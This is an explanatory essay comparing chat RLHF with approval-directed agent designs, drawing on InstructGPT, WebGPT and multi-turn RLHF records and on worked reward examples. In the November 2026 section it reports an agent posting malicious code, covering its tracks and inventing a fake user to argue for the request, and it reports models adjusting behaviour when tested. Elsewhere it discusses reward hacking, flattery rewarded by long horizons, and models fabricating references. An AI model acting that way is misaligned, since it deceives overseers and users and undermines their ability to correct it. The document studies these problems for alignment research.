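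In narrow reward modelling, an agent learns one particular task from a reward model. Recursive reward modelling extends this to general tasks by having the current model help the human. Hubinger notes that recursive reward modelling is not myopic, so an agent trained this way could learn long-term strategies that short-term approval would not encourage. He thinks this could improve performance but could also be dangerous.

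Basic chat RLHF combines features of these schemes:

| Scheme | Who judges | What the model learns to maximize | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-based amplification | A human helped by the current model | Approval of each output | One step |
| Narrow reward modelling | A human without such help | A reward model's score | Can be many steps |
| Recursive reward modelling | A human helped by the current model | A reward model's score | Can be many steps |
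| Basic chat RLHF | A human without such help | A reward model's score | One reply |

Chat RLHF combines the methods of narrow reward modelling with the short horizon of approval-based amplification. It is a simpler relative of approval-based amplification if the horizon matters most, but quite different from it if the help given to the human matters more.

In Hubinger's view, even approval-based amplification doesn't automatically produce an approval-directed agent. He says in a footnote that it could be used to produce one if developers could verify that the model was myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by some fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. A one-step reward doesn't guarantee a myopic model, since a model with long-term aims could also score well on every step.

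He was also less hopeful than Christiano about approval as a signal, because it directly rewards the model for fooling the human. The model might hide facts or obscure its own workings. He mentions a version in which the human scores an answer by how closely it matches what she would have done before seeing it. That would give the model less opportunity to persuade her, though presumably it would also get less credit for good ideas she would never have had.

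Hubinger warned that he was describing his own versions of the proposals, which their creators might not endorse. He thanked Christiano for comments, but that doesn't mean Christiano agreed with the classification.

### Judging the plan or judging the result

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares approval-direction with two other designs. A standard reinforcement learner, like AIXI, has an incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, a term for getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. An observation-utility agent avoids the problem by evaluating each plan with its current utility function. Under that function, there is no value in switching to one that gives everything the maximum score.

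The hard problem arises when the agent has to satisfy a person, because she is part of the world and the agent can manipulate her. Demski's approval-directed agents deal with this by maximizing human approval of individual actions, without planning to maximize approval overall.

Byrnes develops the comparison in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation will deceive the human if that raises the output. An approval-directed agent has the present human evaluate its plans, and she will normally reject a plan to brainwash her. Since no real person could inspect billions of plans, the agent has to consult a learned substitute for her as it thinks. The two rules are roughly

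$$a_{\text{result}}=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[H_{\text{later}}(\text{what she sees after } a)\right]$$

$$a_{\text{plan}}=\arg\max_a\;\hat H_{\text{now}}(\text{the plan behind } a)$$

where $H_{\text{later}}$ is the person's rating afterwards and $\hat H_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's model of her present judgement.

Suppose a chat model has fixed the bill program except for parties of more than ten, and it knows this. It can admit the gap or hide it. A user who sees only the reply rates the honest version 0.7 and the dishonest one 0.95 (all numbers here are invented), so an agent that maximizes her later rating hides the gap. But if someone described both plans to her beforehand, she might still rate honesty 0.7 and rate concealment 0.05, so an agent that consults a good model of her present judgement is honest.

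Byrnes argues that people sometimes work like this. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this counts against the plan. Byrnes presents this kind of pride as a sign that powerful general intelligence can include such a mechanism. He has no design for building it into an AI, and he rejects Christiano's own method, amplification, as unworkable.

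Neither Demski nor Byrnes classifies RLHF in these posts, and their accounts lead to different answers. Demski's definition depends on approval of individual actions. If a whole reply counts as an action, chat RLHF with one reply per episode counts as approval-directed. Byrnes's version depends on where the judge is and what she judges, and chat RLHF fits this version much less well. The rater sees the finished reply and may not know that the model knows about parties of more than ten. She gives a high rating to the reply that hides the gap, and the reward model learns to do the same, but neither evaluates the plan to hide it.

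The reward model is a learned substitute for the human, but in ordinary chat RLHF it scores replies only during training. Developers could also use it when the finished model answers a user, by having the chat model draft several replies and sending the one with the highest score. This would select replies by predicted approval, but the reward model would still score only the text of each draft, not the plan behind it. To meet Byrnes's description, the chat model would have to learn to evaluate its own plans internally, and training on replies doesn't guarantee that.

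RLHF does share one of the two problems that Byrnes takes from Demski: the learned substitute may not match the person it represents. The other problem is the limit that Christiano illustrated with chess, for which Byrnes gives the example of an AI working on advanced nanotechnology whose plans contain concepts its overseer does not understand.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. This problem affects chat RLHF less, because developers can at least collect new comparisons from real people.

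All of this assumes that a trained system aims at something like its reward. One critic of Demski's posts disputed that, arguing that reinforcement learners don't have to pursue reward and that skilful RLHF could give a system good values. Demski replied that feedback can't penalise a system for caring about the feedback process itself, because such a system will do at least as well in training as one with the intended values. For RLHF, these positions are compatible, because training could produce good values even if the ratings alone couldn't distinguish a system with those values from one that wants high ratings.

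### The warning of November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the series' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because training rewards models for high scores rather than teaching them to genuinely help people. Field also reports, in paraphrase, that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

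Christiano's example was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, it posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, it covered its tracks and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the request. The agent sought a human's approval only to complete the challenge. An approval-directed agent would have considered whether its overseer would approve of inventing the second user.

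Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This resembles approval-direction in that the model predicts a judge's opinion, but an overseer who considered it at length would presumably object to good behaviour put on for a test.

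These remarks concern current models, which developers train on both preferences and checked results, so they don't show that preference training caused the behaviour. According to the summary of Christiano's second interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he still thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

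### Descendant or instance

Some people see no special connection between RLHF and approval-direction. A contributor to *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?* calls RLHF a fancy word for reinforcement learning and sees no principled difference between it and the standard kind. The contributor writes that in practice it means hiring workers to think about the task for a few seconds. This overlooks how much the short horizon of chat training changes which behaviour is best, but the name "RLHF" does specify only where the reward comes from. It covers Atari agents trained on approval summed over a whole game as well as chat models trained on single replies, and it doesn't require raters to think for any particular length of time. So RLHF as a whole can't be an instance of approval-direction, though a particular version could be.

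The best argument for classifying RLHF chat training as approval-directed relies on Christiano's early remark that approval-direction is "just an objective". By that standard, a chat model trained on quick ratings could count as a poor approval-directed agent. But Christiano doesn't use the category this way in his later statements. He describes RLHF as the basic form of a wider strategy of learning from expensive evaluations of actions, and he worked on it partly to encourage others to fix its weaknesses.

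"Descended from approval-directed design" fits this testimony better than "an instance of it", although Christiano never explicitly traces RLHF to the 2014 essay. The link is the shared strategy and his attempts to add the assisted overseer that plain RLHF lacked. Calling chat RLHF an instance would require evidence, from developers' own accounts of training, that they gave raters something like the time and help he had in mind.

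## What the published training records show about chat RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public record of chat RLHF. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, is a co-author. OpenAI has published much less about ChatGPT, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) outlines a pipeline modelled on ChatGPT's, and its main steps match InstructGPT's. These papers show what raters did and what the training maximized, but not how a trained network picks its replies.

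### Clips of robots and video games

OpenAI and DeepMind first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. Contractors did most of the rating, working from a task description of one or two sentences and spending three to five seconds on the average pair.

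The researchers then fitted a reward function $\hat r$ to these choices. It gives every step a number, and the difference between two clips' totals determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them:

$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}]=\frac{\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 1})+\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

If the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1, the predicted chance that a person will pick the first is 73%.

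The agent learned to maximize the sum of these predicted rewards over time. In the Atari games the discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 37% as much as an immediate one. A hundred steps is almost seven seconds of play, about four times the length of a clip, so the agent was trained on rewards over a longer period than the people judging it could see.

Suppose that in Enduro, a racing game, braking now would let the agent overtake three cars a few seconds later. Someone who saw only the braking would rate it poorly. The agent would still brake if the later rewards outweighed the low rating. Arthur might brake too, but only if he expected Hugh to rate braking highly after thinking it through.

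People also judged something closer to a result than to a decision. Contractors had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. In the Atari games, the reward function took the last four screen images as its input and had no direct access to the agent's actions. It scored situations, and the agent learned to reach high-scoring ones, so the agent was goal-directed, with a goal learned from people.

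People did look ahead in some of their ratings. In Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the agent learn because it seldom overtook by chance. That resembles foresight approval, but the agent still added up the rewards over many steps. Agents also pursued the learned reward when it no longer matched what people wanted. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

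Christiano and colleagues call the person who compares clips a "human overseer", the term used in the essays on approval-direction. But their agent doesn't meet the fourth condition, because it acts now to gain predicted approval later.

### InstructGPT step by step

OpenAI first had labellers write good replies to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies on about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT had therefore already learned to behave like an assistant before it was trained on anyone's preferences.

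OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking replies. Most of the prompts they worked on came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

For each prompt, a labeller saw between four and nine replies. The labeller scored each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked them all. Ranking four replies produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so for the training set's 33,000 or so prompts, the labellers must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI dropped the ties.

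The next step was to fit the reward model. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the preferred reply in a pair, $y_l$ the other one, and $K$ the number of replies ranked. OpenAI adjusted the model to minimize

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. In a test, reward models trained this way predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model could stand in for a labeller about as well as another labeller could.

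Finally, OpenAI trained the policy against the reward model for 256,000 episodes, using about 31,000 customer prompts. The paper calls this a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that pays out after a single pull. In each episode, the policy writes one reply to a random prompt, and the episode ends when the reward model scores it.

OpenAI added two other terms to this score, so even the training signal was not purely approval. One is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The other rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, because early versions had become worse at some standard language tests.

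Every episode ended after one reply, so the training was myopic between turns. If the prompt was a conversation, the earlier turns were fixed text. Earlier models influenced later prompts in a loose sense, because customers wrote those prompts while using the models, but the training gave no credit for that influence.

Labellers could still take the future into account themselves. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations count asking for clarification as helpful when a request is too confusing. A labeller who rates a clarifying question highly is looking ahead, as Christiano wanted an overseer to do. But OpenAI didn't ask labellers to look very far ahead. It initially asked them whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text.

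InstructGPT's training also resembles the proposal in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, in which the system discards every action that the overseer scores. InstructGPT's labellers ranked replies that were generated for ranking. Nobody had to act on these replies, so they could affect their own ratings only through what the labeller read. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a trained reward model gave the scores, and no reply could change that model. This prevents most of the ways an agent might tamper with its rating, but a reply can still be more persuasive than correct.

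### One reply or a thousand tokens

The training has a horizon of one step only if the whole reply counts as a single action. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), whose method InstructGPT followed, treats each token as a time step. The reward comes only when the summary is finished and is not discounted, so it counts as much for the first token as for the last. InstructGPT's training had no discount either, and its replies could run to 1,000 tokens, so its horizon could be 1,000 steps when counted in tokens.

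The unit matters because the start of a reply can change how someone reads the rest. Suppose an explanation of the bill bug opens by confidently calling it a well-known rounding problem. A labeller who believes this may check the corrected code less carefully, and the resulting high score then reinforces the opening. If each sentence were a separate action, Hugh could object to this one for discouraging scrutiny. InstructGPT's labellers only ranked complete replies, so a misleading sentence could still be reinforced if it improved the overall impression.

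There are good reasons to count the reply as the action. Christiano's later texts allow an action to be a whole task, and most chat replies are much smaller than that. Lambert also describes RLHF as working at the level of the response, unlike the imitation stage, which trains the model to predict each next token. This choice is harder to defend for very long outputs, because the early parts have more chance to influence how a person judges the rest.

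### The labeller and Hugh

Hugh can spend hours on one decision. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how long their labellers took, but *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from another OpenAI project, gives detailed timings. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Labellers typically made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took a little over two minutes, including its share of the reading time. Ranking nine replies and filling in a form for each presumably took longer, but still far less than the afternoon Hugh could spend examining the code.

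Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, almost 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. When a task needed expertise they didn't have, OpenAI generally told them to skip it, whereas Hugh would study the question or get help. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

More time alone would not have been enough. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from ChatGPT's pool to review code that the model had written. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. Some didn't know the software libraries involved. The 50 minutes were for writing a critique, so they don't show how long an ordinary comparison took.

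OpenAI's instructions created another gap between the ratings and a considered judgement. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, in the researchers' words, "this is what we really care about". OpenAI had practical reasons, since it had not yet worked out when the model should refuse a request, but the researchers knowingly trained the model on ratings that differed from their own considered priorities.

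Labellers also knew less than an overseer is supposed to know. Christiano thought an overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows to judge its action. InstructGPT's labellers saw the prompt and the text of the replies, often without knowing the context in which a customer would use them. The researchers couldn't fill this gap because they had no way to find out what the model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

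InstructGPT resembled Arthur in that most of the ratings used in its reinforcement learning were hypothetical, as Hugh's are. People ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts, but a reward model, which predicts what a labeller would prefer, scored the 256,000 training episodes. Whereas Arthur predicts the verdict of someone who has thought for hours, the reward model predicts that of a contractor doing a normal day's work. It was not trained on ratings from a slower and more thorough overseer, so it had little chance to learn what they would be.

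The labeller may not be the overseer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. The early OpenAI work mostly fits the first description. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good according to their own judgement, and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. On this view, the researcher is Hugh and the labellers stand in for him.

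Labellers became better substitutes for the researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the two groups made the same choice only 38% of the time on one summarization task and 44% of the time on a sentiment task. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier summarization task offered more than two options. The 77% is slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves, so the labellers could hardly have matched the researchers' judgements better, though those judgements were still made quickly.

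Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. They studied two existing datasets of ratings and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. So the problem is worst for contested questions, where Hugh's long consideration would matter most.

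### Help for the raters

OpenAI did try to make ratings more considered. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions using a web browser, it gave labellers a long procedure. They read each of two answers with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well the references supported each claim before comparing the answers. Labellers still had to reach their own verdict on the comparison.

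Help from other models was harder to provide. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an experiment in which people compared answers with the help of written criticism. The experiment measured their accuracy by how well they agreed with a group of five unassisted people. Human-written criticism improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from model-written criticism was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers stopped the experiment because it needed so much labelling to show any effect. Model-written criticism did help people find more flaws when they were asked to write critiques.

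Two years later, OpenAI trained a better critic, CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rank critiques of that code. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer bugs than the model did by itself. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of items of ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". This is direct evidence that ordinary ChatGPT raters missed faults that a better-equipped overseer could have found.

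OpenAI apparently didn't use AI critics to help raters in production until well after it launched ChatGPT. In June 2024, about a year and a half after the launch, it wrote in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was "beginning the work" of adding such critics to its labelling. It warned that raters sometimes made mistakes because the critic had invented a problem, and that some answers might be too complex for even an expert with help to judge. The first ChatGPT models therefore probably learned from raters who had no such critics.

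Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes assisted rating among its methods, but warns that a persuasive explanation may lead the rater to defer to the assistant every time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among people who checked facts with an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence. Christiano's overseer depends on her helpers, so she would face the same risk with every difficult decision.

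At least one released reward model learned from assisted ratings. The people who labelled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use search engines and the leading language models of the time. But much of this help served to speed up the work. Language models checked many pairs in advance, and the project prioritized objective and uncontroversial preferences. If an annotator couldn't decide between two replies, the project threw the pair away, whereas a more considered process would have spent extra time on it.

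### Whole conversations

Chat training has continued to treat a single reply as the unit of comparison well after InstructGPT. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that widely used preference datasets mostly contain single exchanges, or pairs of conversations that differ only in the final turn. But some researchers have tried to train models on human or model preferences about longer conversations, which changes what counts as an action.

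Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe ordinary RLHF as myopic, with a horizon of one. They argue that a rater often can't tell whether the model should answer immediately or first ask for more information, because that depends on how the user responds and what the model does next. So they had a judge compare pairs of complete conversations and trained the policy on those comparisons.

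The main test was a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student. The preferences came from a language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, rather than people. It preferred the results of RLHF on whole conversations to those of single-turn RLHF 82% of the time with a teacher model of 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time with one of 770 million.

The researchers also tried two ways of judging a single turn. In foresight approval, the judge compared two possible turns by their expected effect on the conversation. In hindsight approval, the researchers continued the conversation from both turns, and the judge chose after seeing how each ended. With ordinary RLHF, the two methods produced almost equally good teachers, with foresight winning 51.5% of the comparisons. RLHF on whole conversations beat each of them about 60% of the time. In this test, training the policy over the full conversation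 helped more than letting the judge see what happened next.

The longer horizon also rewards influencing the other party. One of the paper's examples is a seller who asks for too much money, which can be part of a strategy for getting a higher price even though it may look like a bad move by itself. A policy trained on the final result learns to make such moves whenever they work. Arthur would make them only if Hugh approved of that kind of bargaining.

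Scoring each reply separately doesn't necessarily keep the training myopic. *InterMT* (2025) models human preferences both turn by turn and over whole conversations, but the effect on the policy depends on how the training combines the scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) scores every reply with a reward model and uses the average as the reward for the conversation. Each score predicts approval of one reply, but a policy trained on the average still acts to gain later ratings. In the earlier choice between guessing at the bug and asking the user about it, this policy should ask, even though the guess would be rated higher at the time.

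In this case, the longer horizon encouraged a useful question but didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Results on a separate evaluation improved and then got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy used some of the same exploits as in single-turn training, such as putting several questions into one reply.

Other systems are still described in terms of preferences but replace the overseer. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a dialogue agent with a model that predicts users' later behaviour over several horizons. The method's preference optimization step derives its preferences from these predictions, so nobody has to approve of a reply. In a live test, the agent increased long-term user retention and improved measures of the therapeutic process. The paper also warns that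 maximizing a single measure of behaviour can produce an agent that harms real users, and it uses simulated users to look for such problems before release.

### Condition by condition

The third condition is the hardest to judge from training records. Stiennon and colleagues experimented with generating up to 512 summaries and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating, but InstructGPT's finished policy normally generates a reply directly, without consulting the reward model. Training on predicted ratings is enough for the broad reading. The strict reading requires the model itself to estimate ratings when it chooses a reply, and no training record can show whether it does.

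The verdicts below are for single-reply chat RLHF as OpenAI documented it for InstructGPT, with later changes noted where they matter.

| Condition | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are what is rated | Labellers ranked whole replies without seeing what users later did with them | Met, if a reply counts as one action |
| The rating is a considered one | One contractor usually ranked the replies, with no recorded AI help and with priorities that the researchers reversed for evaluation; some later projects gave raters critiques or search tools | Not met for InstructGPT; partly met in some later projects |
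| The agent chooses by predicted rating | A reward model predicted preferences during training, but the finished policy replies without it | Met on the broad reading; not recorded on the strict one |
| The agent does not act to gain later ratings | Each episode ended after one reply, but every token in the reply got credit for the final score | Met between replies; not met within a reply if tokens count as actions, or in training over whole conversations |

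## What each training objective makes optimal

Training records show how developers scored a model's replies, but the behaviour that would earn the best score also depends on how training combines those scores and how far it lets the model move from its starting point. For small examples, arithmetic is enough to find the best policy.

### Four objectives in one notation

Let $x$ be the user's message and $y$ a reply. $R(x,y)$ is the overseer's considered rating, and $r(x,y)$ is the rating that training actually uses, which in chat RLHF is usually a reward model's prediction of a quick judgement. An approval-directed agent gives the reply with the highest expected considered rating:

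$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$$

Chat RLHF maximizes the average of $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its optimum is a set of probabilities rather than one best reply. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the solution, which for a single reply is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

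where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it back into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So ideal RLHF multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its rating, then rescales the results to sum to one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the ratings outweigh the starting probabilities.

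When training adds up rewards over many steps, the best action is the one with the highest reward now plus the best total available afterwards. If each action leads to a definite next state $s'$, this quantity, the optimal Q-function, satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

Finally, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an outcome reward as

$$R_{\mathrm{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

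which is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. This number can take the place of $r$ in the RLHF formula or in the sum over steps.

### Three replies about the bill program

Suppose the starting model has three possible replies to the user with the faulty bill program. Reply A lists common causes of such errors but doesn't fix anything. Reply B has a plain explanation and correct code. Reply C has a very neat explanation and code that is still wrong. With $\beta=0.2$ and invented ratings, the best policies are as follows:

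| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Quick rating | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Considered rating | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| RLHF on quick ratings | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| RLHF on considered ratings | 21% | 78% | 1% |
| Outcome reward of 1 for B, same penalty | 1% | 98% | under 1% |

For the quick ratings, multiplying 0.6 by $e^{2.5}$, 0.3 by $e^{3.5}$ and 0.1 by $e^{4.5}$ gives about 7.3, 9.9 and 9.0. Dividing each by their total of 26.2 gives the percentages.

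An agent that always picks the reply with the highest considered rating would give B every time. With quick ratings, the same rule would give C every time. RLHF on considered ratings does far better than always giving C, even though it doesn't follow the 2014 rule exactly. In this example, then, how carefully someone rated the replies matters more than whether the agent always picks the top one.

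The penalty limits the damage from bad ratings. Always giving C would get a rating of 0.9 minus a penalty of 0.46, for a score of 0.44, while the mixture in the table scores 0.65. If $\beta$ fell below about 0.18, C would become the most likely reply, and at 0.1 it would have a probability of 66%. But the penalty also limits the benefit of good ratings. Without it, considered ratings would raise the probability of B from 78% to 100%.

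The outcome reward looks best, but partly because of its scale. It puts B one point above the other replies, while the considered ratings put B only 0.4 above A. If the checker gave B 0.4 instead of 1, B's probability would be 76%, slightly lower than with considered ratings.

The checker also gives A and C the same low score, so A remains six times as likely as C, as it was before training. Training on considered ratings makes A about 27 times as likely as C. An overseer can rate an unhelpful reply above a misleading one, but a checker that only runs the code cannot.

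The numbers are invented, so they don't measure how often real raters prefer replies like C. But the example shows that a policy trained on human approval can give a wrong but persuasive answer a third of the time, even if training works perfectly.

### A second turn

Now suppose the user has written a new version of the program and asks whether it is ready to share with friends. The model can flatter the user or candidly point out that the program is hard to use. Candour gets the higher rating at first, 0.8 against 0.7. But the flattered user is in a good mood and gives the next reply 0.9, whereas the user who heard the truth gives it 0.6. (These numbers are invented too.)

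| | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Candour | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Candour earns more reward when training counts only the first rating, but flattery earns more when both ratings count equally. With a discount factor $\gamma$ on the second rating, flattery earns more once $\gamma$ is above one third. If the starting model is equally likely to flatter or be candid, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the second reply is otherwise fixed, the best RLHF policy flatters 38% of the time when only the first rating counts and 73% of the time when both count equally.

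Every rating here comes from a human, so the model is still trained on approval rather than outcomes. The longer horizon alone makes flattery the better choice, because it rewards the model for changing how the user will rate it later. In the earlier choice between guessing at a bug and asking a question, a longer horizon led to the more useful reply. A longer horizon can favor flattery or usefulness because adding up ratings gives the same credit whether the user is better served or merely easier to please.

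A short horizon doesn't guarantee candour either. If a rater scores the first reply by how happy she expects the user to be by the end of the conversation, she might rate flattery above candour, and one-step training would reinforce the flattery. The short horizon removes the model's incentive to pursue later ratings, but the rater can restore that incentive by predicting those ratings and approving of whatever raises them.

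### Choosing among drafts

Of the procedures that developers have tried with finished models, the closest to the 2014 rule is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a reward model picks one of $n$ drafts:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\ldots,n\}} r_\theta(x,y_i),\qquad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot|x)$$

OpenAI used best-of-n selection in *WebGPT*, its web-browsing model. The team sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. When the team instead used reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred the resulting answers to the ordinary ones only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than selection alone, so the best version of WebGPT did not use reinforcement learning.

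The network that wrote the answers in this version of WebGPT had learned only to imitate human demonstrators. People's approval played no part in its training and affected the answers only when the reward model chose among the drafts. With the usual chat model, approval shapes the network during training, and no reward model is used when it replies. WebGPT therefore meets the third condition, choosing by predicted rating, much more literally than InstructGPT does. The team thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project but doesn't mention approval-direction as the reason.

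Selection can still go wrong in the same way as the rule it resembles. In the example with three replies, if the selector uses quick ratings, C wins whenever at least one draft is C. The probability of this is $1-0.9^n$, which is 34% with 4 drafts, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. If the selector used considered ratings, B would win with probability $1-0.7^n$, which is 76% with 4 drafts and over 99% with 16. With more drafts, the procedure comes closer to always choosing the reply with the highest possible rating, and the choice between quick and considered ratings matters more.

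The WebGPT paper describes this problem. Labellers judged answers partly by their references, which gave the model an incentive to pick sources that labellers would find convincing even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence. The paper reports early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

WebGPT also differs from Arthur in what it rates. Each attempt could include up to 100 browsing actions, such as searching or following a link, but the reward model scored only the finished answer with its references. The team suggests that selection may have beaten reinforcement learning partly because the model could visit many more websites and then judge what it had found "with the benefit of hindsight". The rating is therefore foresight approval of the answer, which nobody has used yet, but hindsight approval of the browsing.

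Scoring actions in hindsight is risky if the browsing can change anything. The WebGPT team points out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this if the model ever stumbled on it. Best-of-64 could select such an attempt too. The team considered the risk very low because WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links. Christiano's concrete design avoids this risk by having the overseer score a proposal that the system then throws away.

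### Turning approval into reward

These examples treat the horizon as a real difference between schemes. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that it makes less difference than it seems, because anyone can rewrite a one-step approval scheme as an ordinary long-horizon one. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval that a supervisor gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Ngo defines a reward

$$r_M(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

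which is the approval for this action minus the discounted approval of the best action available next.

To check that this preserves the best action, put $M$ in place of $Q^*$ in the equation for the optimal Q-function:

$$r_M(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')=M(s,a)$$

Future rewards add back exactly the term that $r_M$ subtracts, so $M$ is the optimal Q-function for this reward. The action with the highest approval now therefore also has the highest total long-run reward.

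The flattery example illustrates this. Take $\gamma=1$, and suppose that the best rating available on the second turn is 0.9 after flattery and 0.6 after candour. The converted reward for flattery is then $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ on the first turn and 0.9 on the second, where nothing is subtracted because no turn follows, for a total of 0.7. For candour it is $0.8-0.6=0.2$ and then 0.6, for a total of 0.8. An agent that looks ahead over both turns is now candid, because the first-turn reward subtracts the higher second-turn rating made possible by the good mood that flattery creates.

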